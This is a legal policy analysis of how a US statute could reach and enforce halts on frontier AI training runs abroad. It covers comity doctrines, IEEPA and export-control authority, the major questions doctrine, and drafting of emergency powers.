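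| US persons anywhere | FCPA; export rules on support | Very high | Cases 1 and 3, and the American staff in case 2 | Moderate: incorporate abroad, or use only foreign staff and suppliers |
| Controlled foreign entities | Title VII amendment; 2012 Iran law; outbound investment rules | High | Adds foreign subsidiaries, and case 2 if the test looks beyond shareholdings | Easy with a fixed percentage, harder with a test of actual control |
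| Items | Foreign direct product rule | High if the act itself defines the items and prohibits their use; otherwise uncertain | Case 3 and any other run on American-designed chips | Hard now, easier as other countries make their own chips |
| Control over data or machines | CLOUD Act | Very high | Cases 1 and 3, and weights stored abroad | Moderate: transfer control to a company outside US jurisdiction |
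| Effects | Antitrust formula; Dodd-Frank section 929P(b) | High if the clause states that the ban applies; lower if it only confers jurisdiction | Widest, and the most reliable link for case 5 | Hard to avoid, but easy to dispute in court |

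## Comity: how a court might narrow a clear statute, and how to draft for it

A halt statute that uses one of these clauses carefully should pass step one. A defendant can still argue that the court should read the statute more narrowly than it is written, or decline to apply it, out of respect for the country where the training happens. Comity is optional, so Congress can decide how much to show in a halt statute. If Congress leaves this open, judges may decide it.

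### What the Fourth Restatement provides

The Fourth Restatement is not law, because its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private association of judges, lawyers and professors. Peters (2022) quotes an observer who compared the institute's restatements to goods in a "marketplace of legal ideas", to which courts and legislatures give whatever weight they choose. Judges cite them often. Dodge (2018), in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)*, describes drafting the part on jurisdiction with two other reporters. Their counsellors included three former Legal Advisers of the State Department and a judge of the International Court of Justice, and the institute's members approved the drafts.

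Four sections matter most to a halt statute:

- Section 404 states the presumption against extraterritoriality.
- Section 405, on "reasonableness in interpretation", lets a court read further limits into a statute as a matter of prescriptive comity, if they are consistent with its text, history and purpose.
- Section 406 tells courts to read a statute consistently with international law where they can. If they cannot, the statute prevails in US courts.
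- Section 407 states the international rule itself, which is that a state may regulate a subject with which it has a "genuine connection". The six bases of jurisdiction are the usual ways to show one.

The rule in section 406 comes from an 1804 case about a schooner, the *Charming Betsy*. Congress had banned people living in the United States or under its protection from trading with France. The US Navy seized the ship from an American-born merchant who had become a Danish subject. The Supreme Court held that the ban did not cover him. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that courts should never read an act of Congress to violate international law if any other reading is possible.

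*Bowman Lives* (Clopton 2011) explains that the presumption considers only territory, while the *Charming Betsy* canon treats territory as one basis for regulation among several. If only *Charming Betsy* applied, a training ban that doesn't specify its geographic reach might cover an American's training run in the Gulf, since a state may regulate its nationals abroad. The presumption would exclude that run. *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes* (O'Sullivan 2018) argues that the modern presumption is so strong that the older canon no longer matters to a statute's reach.

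She is probably right about statutes that don't mention their reach. But once Congress has written "inside or outside of the United States", the presumption is rebutted. A foreign defendant may still argue that "any person" cannot mean literally everyone, and a court could use *Charming Betsy* to limit those words to people and conduct with a genuine connection to the United States. A judge would have less reason to add such a limit if the statute itself listed the connections it requires.

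### The balancing test that the Fourth Restatement dropped

For some years courts handled these conflicts by weighing the two countries' interests. In *Timberlane* (1976), American plaintiffs accused Bank of America and others of conspiring to stop the plaintiffs' Honduran subsidiaries from milling lumber, to monopolise exports to the United States. The Ninth Circuit held that even if US antitrust law covered a conspiracy abroad, a court should weigh seven factors before applying it, including the degree of conflict with foreign law, the parties' nationalities and the relative importance of the effects in each country. Three years later, the Third Circuit used ten factors in *Mannington Mills*.

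The Third Restatement of 1987 presented this practice as a rule of international law. Under section 403, even a state with a valid basis for regulating could not do so if the result would be "unreasonable", judged by eight factors much like *Timberlane*'s. If two states both had reasonable claims and their laws conflicted, each had to weigh both interests, and a state was to defer if the other's interest was clearly greater. For a run in the Gulf, a judge would have had to compare the American interest in preventing a catastrophe with the Emirati interest in a new data centre campus, and section 403 offered no common measure for the two.

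The Fourth Restatement abandoned this rule because its reporters found that states did not generally balance interests case by case. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, reached the same conclusion, although he had hoped section 403 would persuade more courts abroad to do so. The only support he had found was a 1982 German merger decision and the US Supreme Court's decision in *Empagran*. In 1988 the European Court of Justice refused to limit European competition law on this ground.

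Ryngaert still objects to treating reasonableness only as a rule for reading American statutes. He argues that Congress usually has American interests in mind, so a court that looks to Congress's purpose may find an interference reasonable even when the foreign interest is greater. He would base a duty of reasonableness on broader principles of international law, such as non-intervention and proportionality. Dodge (2021) replied that the Fourth Restatement keeps reasonableness as an international rule, in the form of the genuine-connection requirement. Under section 406, neither view would let a US court override a clear halt statute, but a foreign ministry protesting such a statute could well use Ryngaert's argument.

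### Hartford Fire and the "true conflict"

Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs alleged that American insurers had conspired with London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to force certain American insurers to change the terms of their standard liability policies. The alleged conspiracy included refusing certain pollution cover (Childress and Silberman 2024, *Prescriptive Comity*). The London companies said they had complied fully with English law. The trial judge applied the *Timberlane* factors and dismissed the claims against them on comity grounds. The Ninth Circuit applied the same factors to the same facts and reversed.

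In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. et al. v. California et al.* (1993), five US Supreme Court justices let antitrust claims against London reinsurers proceed. Justice David Souter assumed, without deciding, that a court may sometimes decline to apply US antitrust law to foreign conduct. He saw no reason to decline here because there was no "true conflict" between US and English law. English law allowed the reinsurers' conduct but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws by not conspiring.

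Justice Scalia, writing for four dissenters, accepted that the antitrust laws reach abroad but would have used section 403 to limit them. The defendants were British, they had acted mainly in Britain, and Britain regulated the London market itself. He found it "unimaginable" that anyone would think the American claim reasonable. Dodge notes on Transnational Litigation Blog that Scalia quoted the parts of the factors that pointed to Britain and left out the parts about effects in the United States and the people US law protects. The dissent thus shows a weakness of the section 403 test. By 2005 Scalia himself was calling case-by-case adjustment of a statute's reach "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion".

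Souter's rule helps the government because few countries require anyone to train a large AI model, so most developers could obey both a US halt and local law by stopping. But he left open what a court may do when the two laws do conflict, and a foreign government that wanted to protect a training run could create such a conflict.

### Empagran and harm that stays abroad

The defendants in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004) were vitamin makers accused of fixing prices around the world. Buyers in the United States could plainly sue, but the dispute concerned foreign companies that had bought vitamins abroad. The Supreme Court assumed that the higher prices these buyers paid did not depend on the higher prices in America. The 1982 antitrust statute requires the conduct's effect on American commerce to give rise to "a claim". The foreign buyers argued that any claim would do, including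 an American buyer's, while the vitamin makers argued that it had to be the plaintiff's own.

Justice Stephen Breyer thought both readings were linguistically possible and used comity to help choose the narrower one. He held that courts should read an ambiguous statute to avoid unreasonable interference with other nations' authority. Applying US law to foreign conduct is reasonable when the aim is to redress harm in the United States, but that justification is much weaker when the plaintiff's harm is foreign and independent of any harm in the United States. He noted that even countries that agree price-fixing is wrong disagree about remedies, including the triple damages available in US courts.

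The foreign buyers had proposed that courts apply the statute broadly and decline individual cases where comity required it. Breyer rejected that as "too complex to prove workable". He treated comity as a reason for choosing one meaning of a provision for all cases, as section 405 of the Fourth Restatement now does.

The law professor Ralf Michaels has questioned whether the decision respected other nations at all. He argues that it protected companies from rich countries against the customers they had overcharged. The named foreign plaintiffs came from Ukraine, Ecuador and Panama, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's account of his criticism. His objection is fair, because a country with a weak competition authority gains little from the freedom to regulate a global cartel.

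*Empagran* provides a strong justification for a halt statute if the statute's purpose is to prevent death or serious damage in the United States. But a defendant can also rely on the case wherever the wording is loose. If the act covered foreign runs that create "a substantial risk of serious harm" without adding "in the United States", a court would probably read those words into it.

### The split over predominantly foreign cases

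Appeals courts still disagree about whether comity can limit a statute that otherwise covers the case. The dispute began when the Second Circuit dismissed the hedge funds' claims against Porsche as predominantly foreign, and the Ninth Circuit refused to follow it in the Toshiba case. Reinhart's *Second Circuit Grafts Predominance Test on to Morrison* lists the factors the Second Circuit considered, including the foreign defendants, their conduct abroad and the price of a share that traded only on a foreign exchange.

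Labaton's *New Circuit Split Complicates Domestic Securities Test* reports that the First Circuit then sided with the Ninth in *SEC v. Morrone* (2021), a case about a Massachusetts company that sold shares to investors overseas. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, updated in September 2025, reports that the courts are still divided.

The Second Circuit's ruling addressed a real problem. Porsche was not a party to the funds' contracts, and without the ruling, strangers could have exposed it to US law by signing a bet in New York on Volkswagen's share price. But *Morrison* was meant to replace this kind of judgment with a fixed test, so the First and Ninth Circuits seem closer to what the Supreme Court decided.

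The split mainly threatens provisions that rely on step two. Suppose a halt statute bans contracts to rent computing capacity for a covered run but does not mention foreign conduct. If a US cloud company signs such a contract in New York with a Saudi developer for machines in Saudi Arabia, the Second Circuit might call the case predominantly foreign. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Washington State, probably would not. A clause that expressly covers machines abroad would remove most of this risk, because it would show that Congress meant to regulate activity abroad.

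### Test case 3, step by step

In case 3, a foreign developer trains abroad on US-designed chips that it rents from a US cloud company. Suppose the halt statute requires every company subject to US jurisdiction to stop covered runs on machines it controls, "within or outside the United States". Another provision forbids any person from using a US-designed chip for such a run. The government seeks an injunction against both companies, and the host government objects.

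A judge would begin with the text. The cloud company has a weak argument, because the provision names foreign machines and the company's American nationality is a recognised basis for regulating it. The developer has a better one, because the American origin of a chip is not among the six bases and a court could doubt that it creates a genuine connection with a foreign user. Ryngaert raises a similar doubt about sanctions that rest only on a payment in dollars passing through an American bank. The judge might therefore use section 405 or 406 to limit "any person" to people with some further tie to the United States. Renting from an American company could be that tie, but it would be safer to say so in the statute.

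If the host state's law merely permits the run, *Hartford Fire* means there is no true conflict, even if the host government has paid for the power supply and wants the run to finish. The US Solicitor General had proposed a broader test in that case, under which a conflict would also exist if obeying US law frustrated a foreign government's clear policies. Souter's reasoning depended on whether the defendants could obey both laws, so a host with a national AI strategy but no law requiring the training would probably lose.

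The cloud company's contract with the developer does not change this. A company can usually stop work and pay damages, which is expensive but lawful. But if a host court orders the company to keep the machines running, or a local statute forbids it to obey the American order, it cannot comply with both countries' laws.

Courts in different circuits handle a true conflict differently. The Second Circuit's decisions in the *Vitamin C* litigation are the most important warning for a drafter. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin makers for fixing export prices. The makers admitted fixing prices but said Chinese law required it. A jury awarded about $147 million. The Second Circuit threw out the judgment in 2016, and did so again in 2021 after the Supreme Court sent the case back.

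In 2021 the court found a true conflict and then weighed five factors, which Childress and Silberman set out. The defendants' nationality and location favoured dismissal, as did the likely effect on foreign relations. Reciprocity also favoured dismissal, since the United States would expect a Chinese court to excuse an American exporter in the same position. The foreseeable harm to American buyers weighed against dismissal, and the court treated the prospects of enforcement as neutral. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

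*Divined Comity* (Weingarten 2024) calls the *Vitamin C* decision a "grave precedent" for Americans whom foreign companies injure. Childress and Silberman see a possible conflict with *Empagran*, which rejected case-by-case balancing. Dodge argues that *Hartford Fire* supports a narrower rule, a defence for people whom foreign law compels to break US law. Under section 442 of the Fourth Restatement, a defendant raising that defence must show that it probably faced severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. Dodge thinks the vitamin makers had shown neither.

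The government would have a stronger argument in Case 3 than the plaintiffs had in *Vitamin C*, even under the five factors. The cloud company is American and can probably stop the machines from the United States, so an injunction would work. Congress's findings about the danger cannot make a foreign run domestic under *Abitron*, but they would count as evidence of foreseeable harm. The executive branch would also be asking for the injunction as plaintiff, whereas the court in *Vitamin C* noted that the executive had not clearly asked for a different result. The Justice Department maintains in its 2017 antitrust guidelines that courts should not second-guess the executive's view of comity when the government sues. Reciprocity is the hardest factor for the government, because few members of Congress would accept an Emirati order to stop a run in Texas on an Emirati company's machines.

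The host government would probably file a brief explaining its own law, as China's Ministry of Commerce did in *Vitamin C*. In 2016 the Second Circuit considered itself "bound to defer" to the ministry, National Law Review reports. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018). A court owes a foreign government's account of its law "respectful consideration" but need not accept it as conclusive. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg listed what affects its weight:

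- how clear, thorough and well supported it is;
- its context and purpose;
- how transparent the foreign legal system is;
- the role and authority of the body or official that offers it; and
- whether it matches what the government has said before.

The last point mattered in the case because China had told the World Trade Organization that it had ended its export administration of vitamin C in 2002. In case 3, a judge would give more weight to a published law that predates the halt than to a letter from a ministry with a stake in the data centre. The brief is evidence only of what foreign law requires, and does not settle whether a US court should yield to that law.

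The cloud company might add that the order is enforcement on foreign soil, which international law forbids without the host's consent. Dodge's discussion of the *Microsoft* email case suggests an answer. Courts have long ordered companies in the United States to produce documents held abroad, and other states have not protested as they would against foreign police work on their territory. An order served in Seattle and carried out by employees there is arguably enforcement in Seattle. The comparison is imperfect, because copying an email leaves the original in Dublin, while stopping a cluster shuts down an industrial site that the host government may have helped to build.

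### Where clear text ends the inquiry

If a halt statute states that it applies to the cloud company's machines abroad *even where foreign law requires the run to continue*, a judge could not use section 405 to add a limit for foreign law, because any such limit would contradict the text. Under section 406, the statute would prevail even if it violated international law. *Vitamin C* does not contradict this, because the judges in that case were filling a gap in the Sherman Act, an antitrust statute that prohibits conspiracies in very general terms and has no provision on foreign compulsion.

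Some doubt remains, because *Hartford Fire* never decided whether a court may decline to apply a statute that plainly covers the case. Several appeals courts also recognise a separate practice, international comity abstention, in which a judge stays or dismisses a suit so that a foreign court can deal with the dispute. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity*, the Ninth Circuit has dismissed cases on that basis, the Third Circuit rejects the Ninth Circuit's version, and the Supreme Court has avoided the question. A suit to enforce a halt order should be a poor candidate for abstention, since no foreign court is likely to enforce an American halt.

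Remedies are less certain. Judges traditionally have discretion over injunctions and can consider hardship to others, including a foreign state. A court might agree that the statute covers the run but postpone the order while diplomats negotiate. If the run has only six weeks left, the developer could finish it before the order takes effect.

### Four clauses and what speaks for each

**A rule against declining on comity grounds.** Congress could provide that no court may refuse to apply the statute, or deny or delay relief under it, because of international comity. Congress has written similar rules for the act of state doctrine, under which US courts normally do not question a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which lets Americans sue over property that Cuba seized, forbids courts from declining such suits under that doctrine. A 1964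 statute on foreign seizures has a comparable rule but lets the President restore the doctrine in a particular case.

The main argument for such a clause is speed, since it would remove the five-factor test from an emergency hearing. It would also make elected officials responsible for diplomatic friction, which they are better placed than judges to assess. But a judge could no longer prevent a needless conflict that the government had overlooked, which is a reason to copy the presidential exception. The clause should name dismissal, abstention and delay, because courts use "comity" for several different practices and have read the 1964 rule narrowly.

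**A defence for compelled conduct.** It would be unfair to imprison an engineer in America for an act if the host country would have imprisoned her for refusing to do it. Congress accepted that principle for employers when it extended Title VII abroad. An express defence also gives courts less reason to invent a broader one. The danger is that a host government could pass a law ordering every run to continue. The CLOUD Act reduces a similar danger by allowing its comity hearing only for countries that have an agreement with the United States.

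In a halt statute, the defence should excuse a person from punishment without letting the run continue. It could adopt the two conditions in section 442 and also require the defendant to have promptly told the US government about the foreign order. It should exclude laws that a country passes in response to the halt, at least for companies. A company that qualifies should still have to take every step the foreign law allows, such as withdrawing its American staff and refusing to supply more chips.

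**A waiver for countries with an equivalent halt.** If the host country already bans the same runs and enforces the ban, adding an American order creates friction and little extra safety. A waiver would give other governments a reason to pass their own bans and would answer much of the complaint that the United States is regulating other countries. But a country could copy the American threshold into its law and never inspect a data centre, so the statute should make the waiver depend on enforcement as well as wording, require proof such as access to operating records, and let the US government withdraw the waiver quickly. Even when a country has a waiver, the statute should keep American companies bound by their own duties until the local ban is in force.

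**A duty to consult first.** Only the host government can send someone into the building to cut the power, so consulting it has practical value beyond courtesy. A 1991 antitrust agreement offers a working model. It commits the United States and the European Community to notify each other of enforcement that may affect the other's important interests. A strict duty to consult before acting would be risky in an emergency, because it would warn the developer and a defendant could ask a court to cancel the order on the ground that the talks were too short. A better clause would require consultation beforehand where time allows, and otherwise within a few days after the order, and would state that a failure to consult does not affect the order's validity.

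The four clauses can work together, but a comity ban needs an exception for the compulsion defence. Otherwise the government could argue that the ban cancels the defence.

### Whether a unilateral halt invites retaliation

Other governments have fought American laws of this kind, sometimes successfully. When the United States imposed controls on the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid several of its companies to comply, and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. The United States lifted the controls within months. In 1996 the European Union answered the Helms-Burton Act with a regulation that bars European companies from complying with it, and American presidents suspended the right to sue under the act until 2019. China adopted its own rules against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach in 2021.

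A foreign government could respond similarly to a halt. If it forbade local companies to obey, it would create the true conflict that the Supreme Court found missing in *Hartford Fire*, and so strengthen the defendants' case in an American court. It could also seize an American data centre and finish the run with its own staff. Or it could claim the same power for itself and order its nationals to stop AI work in California for reasons unrelated to safety.

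Part of the reply is that other governments already regulate abroad. Childress and Silberman note that the European Union and Japan apply their competition laws to conduct that takes place mainly elsewhere, and that Europe's data protection law expressly covers some companies outside the Union. European derivatives rules use an effects test worded much like the American antitrust formula. These governments could hardly object to extraterritorial law as such. But their courts sometimes show restraint. In 2019 the European Court of Justice refused to make Google remove search results worldwide under the European "right to be forgotten", partly because many other countries do not recognise that right.

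A halt that binds companies in Texas as strictly as those in Abu Dhabi would also be harder to portray as a trade weapon than the pipeline controls were. A statute that applied only within the United States would still affect other countries, since it would encourage developers to move to whichever one scrutinized them least.

That reply is persuasive for American developers and cloud companies, because other states generally accept that the US has some authority over them. It is weaker for the foreign user of an American-designed chip, and weakest for the foreign developer in case 5, whose only link to the US is a risk that its own government may assess differently. The history of the pipeline controls and Helms-Burton suggests that a halt should rely first on the duties of American companies. Orders based on the chip or effects links should require a separate decision about the particular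 run, after consultation if there is time, because they are the most likely to make another government protect the developer.

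## Writing the emergency power: who decides how far a halt order reaches

A halt statute would probably let the President or an agency issue halt orders, because someone has to decide whether to stop a particular training run, likely within days. Congress could instead put the whole ban in the statute, which would leave no delegated power to challenge, but it could not then respond to a run it had not foreseen. A developer that received a halt order could argue that the statute doesn't cover training abroad, and also that Congress never gave the official power to stop training at all.

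Without a halt statute, the President would have to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks these powers by likely usefulness. Two of them concern dealings with other countries, so they are the natural ones to use for conduct abroad.

### The sanctions statute

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The U.S. Code (2000) also requires the threat to have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The President may then prohibit, among other things, the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. The power covers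 only people and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

These conditions fit a halt order poorly. In case 1, the developer would argue that a threat from a Californian company's model comes from California. That argument might fail, because courts rarely second-guess a declared emergency. The government could also easily find a foreign interest in the Gulf data centre, such as a local landlord or lender. But a run in Texas on the developer's own chips may involve no foreign interest. IEEPA could therefore stop the Gulf run but leave the same run lawful in the US.

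IEEPA works best in case 3, because sanctions normally bar American companies from serving certain foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump relied on the act when he told the Commerce Department to write rules on cloud companies' foreign customers. The act also makes it an offence to cause someone else's violation, which could cover a foreign developer that deceived its cloud company about a run.

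Under IEEPA, the President may not regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Congress added this exception in 1988 and later extended it to every format and medium of transmission. The Trading with the Enemy Act, the wartime statute from which IEEPA descends, has the same exception. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exception when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

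No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials. A developer would argue that a file of numbers is information, and could argue the same about the weight updates in case 4. The government would reply that weights work more like a machine than a film. The exception has long excluded materials that certain export controls already cover, as the U.S. Code's amendment notes show, so the government's position would be stronger if it had put those controls on the weights first. The exception helps a developer much less against an order to stop training, because running chips in Abu Dhabi doesn't import or export anything.

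### The export-control statute

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not require an emergency. It lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and later transfers of those items abroad. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) reads the Act as covering commercial AI. The Act has no exception for informational materials, but the department's regulations exclude most published software, probably including model weights that anyone can download.

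Those regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may explain why the June 2026 order to Anthropic covered every foreign national. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, attributes the order to this statute. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, objects that the administration took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it.

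For a halt, the statute's limits matter more than the missing standard, because the statute covers movements of items and some kinds of help from Americans but not training as such. The table gives the likely result in each test case.

| Test case | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. US developer's own Gulf site | Probably reaches the run, if a foreigner has an interest in the site and a court accepts that the threat is foreign | Can stop new chips, code and weights from going there, but has little hold on what is already there |
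| 2. Venture with a 49% US owner | Can bar the American partner and staff from dealing with the venture; reaching the venture itself is doubtful | Can stop technology transfers to the venture |
| 3. Foreign developer renting from a US cloud company | Can bar the cloud company from serving it | Weak, because the department has generally not treated renting as an export |
| 4. Run split between Texas and sites abroad | Can bar dealings with foreign sites, subject to the informational-materials exception | Can require a licence to send weight updates abroad |
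| 5. Foreign developer with no US ties | Can punish Americans who deal with it, but it needs none of them | No hold |
| 6. Foreign government's laboratory | Can freeze the state's property in the United States, but cannot order the laboratory to stop | No hold, unless it uses US-controlled items |

A president could combine the two statutes to isolate many foreign projects. The government can also ask a company to cooperate voluntarily. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes reports that the administration requested a staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But a request works only on a company that wants to stay on good terms with the US government.

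### What the tariff case means for a halt

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from every trading partner. The total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

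IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that a tariff regulates imports. Chief Justice Roberts answered that many statutes grant a power to regulate, but the government could not name one where that power included taxing. When Congress delegates tariff power, it uses words like "duty" and limits the rate, the duration or the procedure. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's almost fifty years. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the key provision, which combine into 99 possible powers, and found that only a tariff would raise revenue.

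Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Thomas and Alito, replied that tariffs have always been an ordinary way to regulate imports. President Nixon's lawyers had successfully defended a 10% tariff under the same words in the older wartime statute. Kavanaugh also thought it odd that a president could ban a product's import but not tax it. His objection made common sense, but the majority considered a tax different in kind from a ban.

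That difference helps the government in a dispute about AI. IEEPA does list the verb "prohibit" and the object "use", so an order forbidding a cloud company to let a foreign customer use its chips would fit the text far better than the tariffs did. But the Court described the nine verbs as ways to sanction foreign actors or control domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce, and a general order to stop AI training does not fit that description. IEEPA doesn't mention research or computing, and a judge would ask why no earlier president had found in it a power to shut down a field of research in the United States.

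### The dispute over major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an official who claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In 2023 the Court used it to hold that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules did not allow cancelling $430 billion in debt. Roberts also applied the doctrine to the tariffs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) counts three camps of three justices each on the Court.

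Roberts's camp refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, warning that emergencies are a ready excuse for taking power from Congress. Kagan's camp saw no need for the doctrine because it thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs. Kavanaugh's camp accepts the doctrine in domestic cases but would not apply it to foreign affairs, where, in his view, Congress often means to give presidents room to act. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* lists four factors that his camp uses to judge whether authorisation is clear: the novelty of the use, past presidents' claims, the official's expertise and the obscurity of the wording.

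Even the justices who sided with Roberts disagree about what the doctrine is. Barrett had earlier imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. Barrett thinks common sense and context show that this goes too far, and she treats the doctrine as a way of reading statutes with the same common sense and attention to context. Gorsuch replied that an amusement park plainly is fun. He argued that the trip goes too far because of a separate rule that an agent needs clear permission for anything extraordinary. He seems right that the words alone don't exclude the trip, though Barrett could fairly answer that people always read instructions in light of who gave them to whom.

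If a halt order rested on general emergency language, the government could find its foreign part easier to defend against the major questions doctrine than its domestic part. Six justices would apply the doctrine to an order stopping runs in Texas. Only three have applied it to a foreign-affairs statute, and even they stressed that the power to set peacetime tariffs belongs to Congress alone. Gorsuch accepts that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. The presumption against extraterritoriality, however, makes the foreign part harder to defend.

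To invoke the major questions doctrine, a developer would need to show more than the size of the AI industry, because significance alone does not trigger the doctrine for most of the justices, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. But the novelty of a halt would give the developer plenty to argue. A drafter can avoid the dispute by expressly authorising a halt. This does not require a special word. Gorsuch wrote that "tax on imported goods" would have authorised the tariffs just as "tariff" would. Words that clearly authorise a halt do not show that it applies abroad, so the statute needs to state both clearly.

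### Whether an agency can supply missing reach

Under *Chevron* (1984), courts deferred for forty years to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the Supreme Court consistently applied its ordinary rules of deference to questions of geographic scope. An agency could therefore hope to settle some details of a statute's reach by regulation.

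The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now find the single best meaning of a statute themselves. An agency's view may still persuade them, particularly on technical matters, but they need not accept it. Older decisions that upheld particular regulations remain binding where they applied before, but they don't help a new statute.

*What Does Overruling Chevron Mean for Transnational Litigation?*, a post on Transnational Litigation Blog, examines a 1976 act that requires companies to notify the government before large mergers. The act doesn't mention foreign mergers, but the Federal Trade Commission's rules cover some of them, even between two foreign companies. The commission may "define the terms" of the act and make "necessary and appropriate" rules, but the post questions whether either phrase lets it decide how far the act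 extends. The commission may also exempt transactions, but a transaction needs an exemption only if the act already applies to it.

Even if a statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad, a court may reject an agency's rule about how far it reaches. The Volcker Rule, a 2010 ban on certain trading by banks, exempts trading that "occurs solely outside the United States". Regulators defined that phrase partly by where a bank's staff and financing are. According to the blog, most judges would probably look only at where the trade took place. If a halt statute covered training "connected with the United States" and left the details to the Commerce Department, a court might similarly reject a rule that counted American-designed chips as a connection.

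Congress can still delegate the question expressly. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that *Chevron* never governed discretion that Congress had expressly given an agency. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2024) gives the example of a health insurance law that tells an official to "define the dependents" insurers must cover by issuing regulations. A halt statute could likewise tell the Secretary of Commerce to define which foreign companies count as controlled foreign entities. A court would then ask whether the definition stayed within the grant and whether the Secretary had good reasons for it.

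The blog's author still thinks agencies are better than courts at setting such limits, because agencies understand the options and the likely conflicts with other countries. That is a good reason to delegate some details, such as the test of control in case 2, but not to leave the whole question of reach to an agency, which would also raise the constitutional objection.

### How much power Congress may hand over

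Only Congress can legislate, so when it delegates power to an official, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. In the latest major challenge, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices upheld charges on phone companies that subsidise service in poor and rural areas, although Congress had set no maximum charge. Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the delegated power. She also noted that a power affecting the whole economy needs more guidance than a narrow, technical one.

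Gorsuch, who dissented, calls this test relatively lax, and a halt statute that states the danger and lists the connecting links should pass it. In *Panama Refining* (1935), the Court struck down a law that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas because Congress hadn't said when he should. A statute that let the President halt AI training "as he sees fit" would have the same defect.

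*Curtiss-Wright* (1936) is a better model. Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace and had consulted other governments in the Americas. The Court upheld the law and wrote that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs. But the statute was also narrow, as Gorsuch pointed out in the tariff case, because it named the goods, the countries and the finding the president had to make.

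Justice Thomas, by contrast, believes Congress may delegate most powers freely, including power over foreign trade, but not the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. On that view, a ban on exporting chips would be safe, but an order that exposed an engineer in Texas to prison might not be. No other justice joined his opinion, but a drafter can easily guard against his theory by defining the crime in the statute and letting the official decide only when it applies and to which runs.

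### Drafting the grant

The grant of power should name both the activity and the place. It could authorise the President to "prohibit the training of artificial intelligence systems, inside or outside the United States". Congress should also decide whether the President or an agency signs the orders. The Commerce Department already controls chip exports, so it could show relevant expertise, and a developer could challenge its orders under the Administrative Procedure Act. A presidential order might be faster and carry more weight abroad, but the statute would need to provide its own way to challenge the order in court.

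The statute's trigger should cover a danger from any source, because copying IEEPA's foreign-threat requirement would give the developer in case 1 its best argument. The official might have to find reasonable grounds to believe that a run, or runs of a defined type, would create a substantial risk of mass death or serious damage in the United States. If the statute required proof that harm was imminent, the official couldn't use the power until the danger was obvious. A computing threshold also helps, but developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so Congress could let the official lower the threshold as far as a fixed minimum.

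The statute should list every connecting link on which an order may rely, and provide that an order may apply to any conduct on the list and to nothing else. The official could use only the US-person link at first and add the chip link later, but could not invent a new one. A foreign developer might find an arrangement that Congress missed, but a list is still safer than a catch-all such as "any other sufficient connection", which a court would probably read narrowly.

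Orders also need an end date. Under existing law, Congress can end a declared emergency only by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. PolicyRisk counts about 43 emergencies still active in April 2026, the oldest from 1979. Sanders's data centre moratorium would last until Congress passed other AI laws, which it might never do. A better model is a trade statute that lets the President impose an import surcharge for 150 days, after which only Congress can extend it.

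An AI halt order might lapse after 180 days unless the official made a fresh finding, and after a year unless Congress voted to extend it. The danger is that the Senate fails to vote while the risk remains, the order lapses, and developers resume work from saved copies. Guaranteed floor votes before the deadline would reduce that danger but not remove it. Congress could instead let the President renew the order indefinitely, but the tariff decision suggests that courts are more willing to read a statute as granting a large power when that power has real limits.

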